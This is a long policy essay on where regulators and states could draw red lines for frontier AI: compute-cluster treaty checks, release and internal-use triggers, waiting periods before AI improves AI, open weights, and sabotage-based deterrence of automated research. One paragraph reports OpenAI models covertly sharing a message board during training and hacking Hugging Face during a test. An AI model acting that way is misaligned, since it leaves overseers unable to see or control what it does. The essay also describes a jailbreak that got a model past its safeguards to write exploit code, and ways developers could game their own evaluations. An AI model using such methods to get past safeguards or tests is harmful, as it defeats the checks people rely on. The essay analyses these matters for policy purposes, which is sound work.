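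Expelling inspectors gives warning, which is more useful when the forbidden work takes a long time. North Korea needed months to separate plutonium from its stored fuel and almost four years to test a bomb. A large data centre could pass the draft treaty's limit within hours of the inspectors leaving. Training would produce a file that its owner could copy to other sites, so bombing the building afterwards might not undo the breach.

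### Finding a data centre

Inspectors have to find the chips themselves, or signs of a building full of them, because chips leave no particles that a swab could pick up. The largest data centres are easy to find because of their size and power use, and because companies often announce them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. They consider it unclear whether the services could find sites with 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

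The table lists these judgments alongside two calculations. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The training times assume, as the draft does, that the chips use an 8-bit format at half their top speed, or about 989 trillion operations per second each.

| Size of site (H100s) | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Can outsiders find it? |
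|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | Quite difficult |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years | Harder still |

A 100,000-chip site uses as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes and releases nearly all of it as heat, which infrared cameras on satellites can detect, but sixteen chips use less power than one fast charger for electric cars. Power use and heat also cannot show what a building is computing. A cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data centre can look much like an AI site from above, just as a silo with an SS-11 missile looked like one with an SS-19.

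Sites of 100 to 1,000 chips matter most to the draft treaty because they are small enough to escape notice and could pass its limit of 10²⁴ operations in twelve days to four months. They would be too slow for a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations. Nesov made a similar point in reply to backslashN, who had called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for treaties that rely on checking compute. Nesov estimated that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0, an earlier model in that line, would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods. If the most dangerous capabilities begin at that level or higher, hidden sites of 1,000 chips are not yet a serious threat.

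They will become one if algorithms keep improving. At the sixfold annual rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, and 1,000 chips could reach it in about a month. After four years, sixteen chips could do it in eight weeks, if their memory could hold the model. Visibility is also the weak point of proposals to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think rivals can probably see one another's projects well for now, because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

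The draft treaty would forbid research that makes training more efficient. Without this ban, inspectors would have to find smaller clusters every year, and eventually home computers. But research has no obvious trigger and can happen on a whiteboard. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect it, on the grounds that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The ban would be much harder to enforce than the register of sites, but over several years the register depends on it.

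### Old chips, scattered chips and harmless ones

Inspectors could track new chips more easily than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but nobody could easily build another in secret.

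Tracking new chips does not cover the chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of chips left unmonitored, even if they soon become a small share of the total. If a country with a million chips hid 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could pass the treaty's limit in little more than a day and reach 10²⁶ operations in four months. A company that had obtained its chips by evading American export controls would also have a reason not to register them, because it would have to admit the evasion.

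A project could also split its chips into groups of sixteen or fewer and link them over the internet. To prevent this, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task, wherever they are. It also limits their total memory, because spreading a large model over many small sites is slow. But inspectors who found one group would see only a legal set of chips. They would need to find the other groups or intercept the traffic between them, and the line would again depend on evidence from inside. Locks built into the chips might eventually solve this by letting inspectors check the chips remotely. The draft cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that locks able to withstand a government trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop.

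A limit of 16 H100s is also a point on a continuous scale, and adding a seventeenth chip makes no special difference. In mid-2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000, so a household would not exceed the limit by accident, but a university department, hospital group or film studio might. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be enough. Because no clear boundary separates AI chips from others, the rule is based on computing capacity and could also cover computers used for weather forecasting or engineering simulations. Newer chips are faster, so each year it takes fewer of them to reach the limit.

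The draft tries to ease this burden by letting owners keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, and by allowing the technical body to exempt work such as self-driving cars and medicine. The burden would still be much heavier than that of the safeguards on nuclear material, which most businesses never handle. But if only undeclared clusters were banned, a weather service could keep forecasting after some paperwork and a visit from inspectors, which it could not do under a ban on large computers.

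Scher and colleagues also consider phasing in the rule. Governments would declare sites of more than 100,000 chips within ten days, those above 10,000 in the following thirty, and smaller ones later as inspectors improved. This follows the example of the 1963 test ban, which left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. Phasing would set each limit where outsiders had a fair chance of catching a violation, but it would also give a government planning to cheat several weeks to break up its larger clusters and move the chips to smaller sites.

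## Release and first internal use of an AI model

Inspectors could learn from a register of computing sites where a developer trains its models, but not how capable the models are. Capability grows over months of training and testing, and a model does not become dangerous on any particular day. A rule can instead use a dated event as its trigger, such as when the developer finishes a training run, lets its own researchers use the model, gives access to a few partners, or opens it to the public. Another possible trigger is the publication of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which lets anyone with enough chips run a copy.

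| Event | Who can see it | What a government can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | The developer | Forbid any use of the model |
| The developer's researchers start using the model | The developer, and any outside evaluators working there | Stop the use, but not undo the research already done |
| Outside partners get access | The developer and the partners | Have the access withdrawn |
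| The public gets access through the developer's servers | Everyone | Have the access withdrawn |
| The developer publishes the weights | Everyone | Punish the developer |

### Rules that start at release

Release is easy to see because the developer wants people to know about it. The company announces a date and a price, and competitors, journalists and foreign governments can open accounts that day. Each of them knows that the others can too, and enforcers who have to act together need this shared knowledge. Much of the danger also starts at release, since most criminals cannot get access to the model before then.

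Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer has completed "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making a model available on the EU market. Supplying it free of charge or to a single business customer counts, so a developer cannot reach the trigger gradually.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also counts back from release. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when the first of these partners gets access, which may be weeks before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

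The date of release is a clear trigger, but the order applies it only to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a threshold of hacking ability, which officials measure with classified tests. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but the public cannot know where the threshold lies. The order also states that it does not create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

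### June and July 2026

Adam Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the United States has ended up with a licensing system anyway. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, and bases the argument mainly on the weeks after the order.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the public and had extra software to block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, American and British government testers helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them.

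Three days later, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department, issued under the department's export-control powers, that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

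The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models, including the company's own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it still trained a new filter. It said the filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests.

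While Fable was still switched off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, Axios reported on 25 June (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch, and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

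Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

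The June directive was a response to a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, rather than to the release of Fable 5. Government testers had known about the model before it came out, and the Commerce Department acted only after hearing of the Amazon report. The seriousness of a jailbreak is a matter of degree, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases would stop, because no company can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak.

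Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a score would help companies decide what to fix first, but as a trigger for withdrawing a model it would have the usual faults of a number on a scale. Anthropic also distinguishes narrow jailbreaks from "universal" ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak would make a better line because testers can demonstrate it to one another, though they could still argue about what counts as a whole class.

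The directive's legal basis was uncertain too. The Commerce Department used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. Regulators had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and people who query Fable receive only its replies, not the model itself.

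A red line normally starts with a demand, but here the punishment came first and other companies had to infer the demand from it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes the June controls as an implicit threat behind every later request. OpenAI's decision two weeks later fits that reading, but OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release and had promised to comply with the executive order, so it might have agreed without that threat.

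Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to get information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner listed open questions, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with other governments. Developers can ask officials where the line is, but foreign governments and competitors outside the framework have to guess from what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6.

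### Months inside the company

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, gives it to its own researchers in February and plans to give it to outside partners in July. If the developer took part in the American framework, the government would get access in June. By then the model could have spent four months helping to build its successor, and a foreign intelligence service might have stolen it. The 90 days in the draft order would have moved the government's access only to April.

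Outsiders depend largely on the developer to tell them what happens during these months. Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos line in April 2026, two months before Fable 5 came out. Its *When AI builds itself* described how staff had moved from writing code themselves to using chatbots and then autonomous agents. According to Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, the company announced in November that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. These disclosures are useful, but Anthropic chose when to make them.

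A developer may not know what its own models are doing. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes a group of OpenAI models that shared what was in effect a message board for months during training. The company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a test of their hacking skills. A government relying on OpenAI's reports could not have learned of this before OpenAI did.

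The law requires little before release. According to the recitals of the EU AI Act, the duties on a model do not apply if its developer uses it only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company that kept its best model for research and sold only weaker ones could argue that the best one was exempt. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to cover internal use in their risk plans and to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The company writes both the assessment and the summary, and it does not need the state's permission to use the model.

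No disclosure rule covers most information about how companies automate their research, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommended that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and install tools to catch AI agents starting unauthorised training runs. Both recommendations would apply once AI agents "significantly" automate or speed up AI development, so developers would have to judge for themselves when that point had been reached.

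A company's servers can log which employee ran which model and when, so an evaluator with access to the logs could often date a model's first internal use to the minute. A rival state has no instrument that can detect this use remotely, as a seismometer can detect a nuclear test, because a data centre looks the same from outside whichever model it is running.

### A waiting period before research use

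In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule that would apply inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

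The speed limit is a waiting period, which Amodei describes in a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei argues that AI's role in building AI spans a broad spectrum, from filtering training data to creating successor models with no human involvement, and that a waiting period is a principled way to draw a line somewhere on it.

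Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable.

The proposal's discrete event is the first use of a model in research, which happens on a date. The length of the wait is a number, and day 60 is not meaningfully different from day 59. But everyone who counts from the same date gets the same total, so the length would not cause arguments over measurement.

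The start of the waiting period is harder to define. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and often continue to train it after it becomes useful. A researcher could use a copy saved the week before training officially ended, before any waiting period had begun. To prevent that, a rule would have to cover every copy from the same training run and specify whether further training restarts the waiting period.

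The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is a matter of degree, which invites salami tactics. Suppose regulators require a waiting period for any model that scores at least 10% higher than the previous one on an agreed index. A company that finishes a model every month, each 4% better than the last, would never have to wait, yet after a year its models would be 60% better. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period. The third model would then be 12.5% ahead and would have to wait. The company and its regulators would still have to agree on the index.

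Another difficulty is deciding what counts as research to improve capabilities. A tool that speeds up experiments helps a team studying safety as much as a team trying to raise test scores. A company could say a given use was for safety, just as Khrushchev said his missiles were for defence. Evaluators inside the company could check some of these claims by reading logs and talking to staff. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, though no law requires it.

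Most of the published criticism is that the wait would gain little time. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, called the 14-day version so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. If AI reached the point of no return after six more generations of models, and research stopped completely during each wait, the waits would add 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do.

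Research would continue during the wait because the company could still use its previous model. Suppose that model makes research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it five times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company would do research that would take 240 days without AI. The new model would have done the same research in 48 days, so the wait would delay the company by only 12 days.

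Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the same reasoning to a forecast of how fast AI would speed up its own development, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". The estimated delays depend on the forecast being roughly right, and would be longer if the jump between successive models were larger.

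Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called the essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows, so the United States would need an international agreement. Other critics want less regulation. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

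AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only some months after it finishes training, perhaps nine. The rule would apply to every model, so nobody would have to decide whether one was significantly better than another. But it would also hold back models that pose no danger, and auditors would still need to recognise which uses count as AI research.

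The nine-month rule also depends on when a model counts as new. If a company fine-tunes a nine-month-old model and the result keeps the old date, the company can go on improving it indefinitely without waiting. If fine-tuning resets the date, the company has to wait nine months after every small repair. The Soviet Union used a similar ambiguity when it presented the SS-25 missile as an improved SS-13. A rule on AI models would probably need a limit on how much an old model could change, as SALT II had for missiles, and would lead to the same arguments over measurement.

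### Tests on a declared date

Companies have already promised to act when tests show that a model has become dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these promises. Developers commit to test for capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. They also commit to strengthen their security and safeguards as a model approaches the threshold.

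Some of these thresholds are close to yes-or-no questions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the code of two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox. The model found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "Critical" level for hacking, but limited this conclusion to "the conditions tested".

Test conditions can determine whether a model appears to have crossed a red line. Suppose a model can produce a complete attack in one attempt out of 50. Testers who stop after 20 attempts have a 67% chance of seeing only failures, and might report that the model cannot do it. If they make 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about whether the same model had crossed a line, even one that sounds absolute.

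A company that chooses its own test and date can get the answer it prefers in several ways without reporting anything false. It can test a copy saved before the final stage of training, limit the testing time, or leave out tools that customers will have. It can also run the test after its researchers have used the model for months, when the result can no longer affect that use. An AI company can sell a model without running the most alarming test, whereas missile designers had less freedom because a state had to fly a missile before relying on it, and foreign radars tracked the flights.

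One remedy would be a law forbidding developers to use a new model in their own research until outside evaluators had tested it with the same tools the researchers would have. The trigger would be a missing test, and whether a test took place is a clear fact even if its result is open to argument. A type rule, which treats the best performance of any copy in any test as the performance of every copy, could settle some arguments about the result.

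The test would still need consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to conduct mandatory testing of models before release. The center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on the center's staffing. Without a deadline, however, officials could block a model by never finishing the test.

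### Publishing the weights

Publication of a model's weights is the clearest of these events, because anyone can see it and the file is either online or not. It is also the hardest to reverse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for every user in June because the model ran on servers that the company controlled or could cut off. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people in many countries would have had copies by 12 June, and a letter from the Commerce Department would have had very little effect. The new filter that ended the dispute would not have helped either, because part of Fable's protection came from separate programs that checked requests, and someone running a downloaded copy could leave those out. Since Fable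 and Mythos shared one underlying model, publishing Fable's weights would have been close to publishing Mythos.

Publication may also weaken the government's legal powers. American export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, according to the essay in the Harvard Law Review. A Biden administration rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

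One obstacle is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. American courts generally require licensing systems for speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. A threshold based on classified tests would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards.

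The threat of punishment has to deter a developer before it publishes a model's weights, because no one can recall the copies afterwards. A government can still fine the company or prosecute its managers, which may deter the next developer. A nuclear test that breaks a ban gives a better weapon only to the state that carried it out, whereas published weights are available to everyone, so a single publisher is enough to defeat the rule. If ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently had a 95% chance of holding back in a given year, the chance that all ten held back would be about 60%.

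A ban on publishing any weights would be simple, but it would stop universities and small companies from sharing thousands of harmless models. A narrower ban would have to identify the dangerous models, which again requires measuring capability. Regulators could rely partly on the developer's behaviour. If a company had restricted a model to selected partners because of what it could do, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, the law could forbid publishing the weights of that model or any model built from it. Officials would not have to set a threshold score. But companies would have a reason not to restrict their models, and the ban would not cover a developer that published everything it made.

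A thief could also publish the weights or secretly keep them. The threat of punishment gives developers a reason to protect the weights, but a foreign intelligence service that had stolen them would have little reason to fear an American fine.

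## Fully automated AI research as a red line between states

Amodei's waiting period would bind only companies under the law of the country that adopted it, so the United States could not use it to make a laboratory in Beijing wait. A state that worries about research abroad can negotiate or threaten, and either way it needs a line that it can monitor from outside and that its rival understands.

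The quantity here is the share of AI development that AI systems do. It ranges from none, when people do all the work, to all, when AI systems choose what to study, write the code, run the experiments and train the next model, which then continues the work. Companies move along this scale one task at a time. The best-known proposal for a red line sets the trigger at full automation, when people no longer take part.

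### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

The paper argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one state dominate the rest, or could escape the control of the state that built it. Other states have reason to prevent both outcomes. They also have the means, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres and on companies with poor security. Each state should therefore expect its rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after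 the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying, then steal a model or quietly spoil its training, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants. Missile strikes would follow, and in the worst case attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they are analysing this dynamic and not advocating attacks, though they suggest ways to make it more stable, such as building data centres far from cities.

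MAIM depends much more than nuclear deterrence does on knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and states threaten to retaliate only after one, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI working at once, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Their combined raw speed would equal that of a million researchers. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, they would make a decade of progress in a year.

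Hendrycks gave a shorter version in a post on X, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes. His example of a red line was thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected the process to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

A simple model shows why the end of the scale near full automation matters. If AI does its share of the work instantly and people take as long over theirs as before, the speed of research depends only on how much work people still do.

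| Share of the work done by AI | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No limit set by people |

Automating the first 90% of the work makes research up to ten times as fast, and automating the next 9% makes it up to ten times faster again. A line at the point where people no longer do any of the work is therefore less arbitrary than the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. But only the word "fully" separates 99% from 100%, and a laboratory at 99% would already be alarming. Research would also be slower than the table suggests, because experiments have to wait for chips.

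### Where the scale stood in 2026

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's AI testing body, wrote to the prime minister about these risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported from the letter that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

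An S-shaped curve drawn through Anthropic's two figures would pass 90% in February 2027. Two points are far too few for a forecast, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over. Still, a government that planned to agree on a line once AI did half the work might have only weeks to negotiate it.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in October. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, summarised the results in a letter to a parliamentary committee. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused most of the acceleration.

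If so, AI alone made progress more than one and a half times as fast. In the simple model, AI doing 26% of the work could make progress at most 1.35 times as fast, so AI is probably also speeding up the work that people still lead. The share of research that AI does is therefore a different quantity from the speed-up it brings, and a state that drew a red line on one would not control the other.

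### What a rival could see

A data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is computing, so to spot a recursion a state would need evidence from inside the company, such as staff messages, records of what the chips are doing, or signs that researchers have stopped writing code. Hendrycks and colleagues think this evidence would be easy to get. They write that at most companies a spy would need only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program.

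Legitimate observers have found it harder to get information. Anthropic let METR see internal data but redacted parts of the published report because they could help competitors. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy (Byrne, 2026). A rival government has even less chance of getting such a report by asking.

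In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes the difficulties of monitoring a rival's AI progress. States can count chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much and leave no trace that outsiders can see. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and a state has to watch many laboratories at once. Spying also raises tension, since an agent who steals a progress report could as easily steal the model.

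Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed breakthroughs. Suppose one of twelve laboratories has started a recursion, and an intelligence service has a 90% chance of flagging it and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average the service flags 0.9 guilty laboratories and 1.1 innocent ones, so a flagged laboratory has only a 45% chance of being guilty.

A frightened state might attack anyway. If it considers being dominated ten times as bad as attacking a harmless project, and expects an attack to work, it should attack whenever the chance that the project is dangerous exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The two allies enforcing sanctions together each needed to be 70% sure that the other would take part. A state that can attack alone doesn't need that assurance, but it may act on very weak evidence.

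Having several rivals makes this worse for the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any" rival finds the risk unacceptable. If three rivals each have an independent 20% chance of reaching that view, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. The effective red line is set by the rival least willing to accept the risk, and the developer may not know where that line is.

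One proposed remedy is to let an AI system inspect the data centre. It would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the developer was complying, so the inspecting state would learn no secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspector.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published the draft treaty on chips, wrote an essay on MAIM. The essay lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet and identifies problems with how MAIM meets most of them.

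| Condition | MIRI's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A rival cannot do the feared thing without crossing the line | Doubtful, because the line leaves so little margin |
| The enforcer can monitor the line | Probably not from abroad |
| The enforcer can communicate the line clearly | Not as MAIM stands, because the line is not precise |
| The enforcer is able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a project |
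| The enforcer is willing to carry out the threat | Doubtful for open attacks, which could start a war |
| The threatened cost exceeds what the rival could gain | Doubtful, when the prize may be world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear of failure could restrain it and fear of losing the race could do the opposite |

MIRI argues that the moment automated researchers start work is about the latest point at which a state could react. If research ran at ten times the normal pace, a government that took ten weeks to notice the automated researchers, check the evidence and decide to attack would be responding after about two years' worth of normal progress. By then, the developer could also have copied the new model elsewhere.

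The line is also open to salami tactics, because the speed-up that AI gives researchers increases smoothly. Over several months, a company might hand over debugging to AI, then experiment design, then the choice of research questions. No single step would be clearly different from what its rivals had already tolerated.

Drawing the line earlier, at developing a model that could automate research, creates other problems. Companies improve models broadly, so a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, and a ban on improving research ability would restrict programming ability too. A foreign government would also have to judge, from a distance, abilities that even the developers cannot fully predict and often extend after training.

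Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when the threat applies. To avoid the circularity, the state might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which is close to blackmail.

Sabotage might also fail. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers watch training closely and can restore a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. In the strategy games described in the MIRI essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. The games are a small sample, and their players had to guess how well sabotage works.

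Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and judge that MAIM lacks four: a clear red line, a visible attack, an attacker whom the victim can identify, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are uncertain about the other three. They also doubt that governments would act in time. Training AI models is now seen as normal business and firing missiles at data centres is not, so leaders would need to be very confident of the danger before they reversed that view.

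Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, raised a different problem, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja. A state that obeys the threat gives up the same AI project it would lose if it ignored the threat and was sabotaged, so it might as well try. A nuclear attacker, by contrast, risks losing cities that it would have kept by not attacking.

### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja answered MAIM's critics in September 2025. They maintain that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people is a usable red line, and that disrupting such a fleet would clearly be justified. They write that in most projections this recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, while David Abecassis, one of the critics, thinks it could take days or weeks. If the line turned out to be too late, inspections set up under MAIM could support earlier red lines.

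They also answer the RAND objection. A state that continues has to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions to everyone else. Threats aimed at especially risky methods may push it towards safer ones even if it keeps racing. This makes MAIM useful for slowing a rival, but the claim that it deters still depends on the later rungs of the ladder, where attacks go beyond the AI project.

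Their main reply is that deterrence does not need precise lines stated in advance. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The example shows that a vague line can hold, but it is hard to know how much the threat contributes, because a rival gains little from causing a blackout outside a war. A national blackout is also sudden and public, whereas a company automates its research over months in private. Smaller intrusions have continued below the line. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport organisations to prepare for possible attacks in a crisis.

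The American cyber policy also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could draw a nuclear response under a policy the United States stated in 2018. The vagueness would then restrain the state trying to stop the AI developer, though it is supposed to restrain the developer.

Hendrycks and Khoja take their other example from law, which often uses words such as "reasonable" and still constrains behaviour. They consider tax law fragile because it avoids such terms. They have a point about precision, since people find ways to stay just inside an exact rule, much as Russia gave its missile's range as 480 kilometres under a limit of 500. But "reasonable" works because courts decide what it meant in each case, publish their reasons and usually impose a limited penalty that the loser can appeal. No court could do this between the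 United States and China, and a wrong guess about what the term meant could lead to the destruction of a data centre or start a war.

Both examples also blur Altman's distinction between a clear demand and a clear consequence. Like Kennedy in 1962, a state enforcing MAIM could be vague about its response, such as whether it would use hackers or missiles, but its rival would still need to know what to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they agree that a threat tied to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too empty to shape anyone's expectations.

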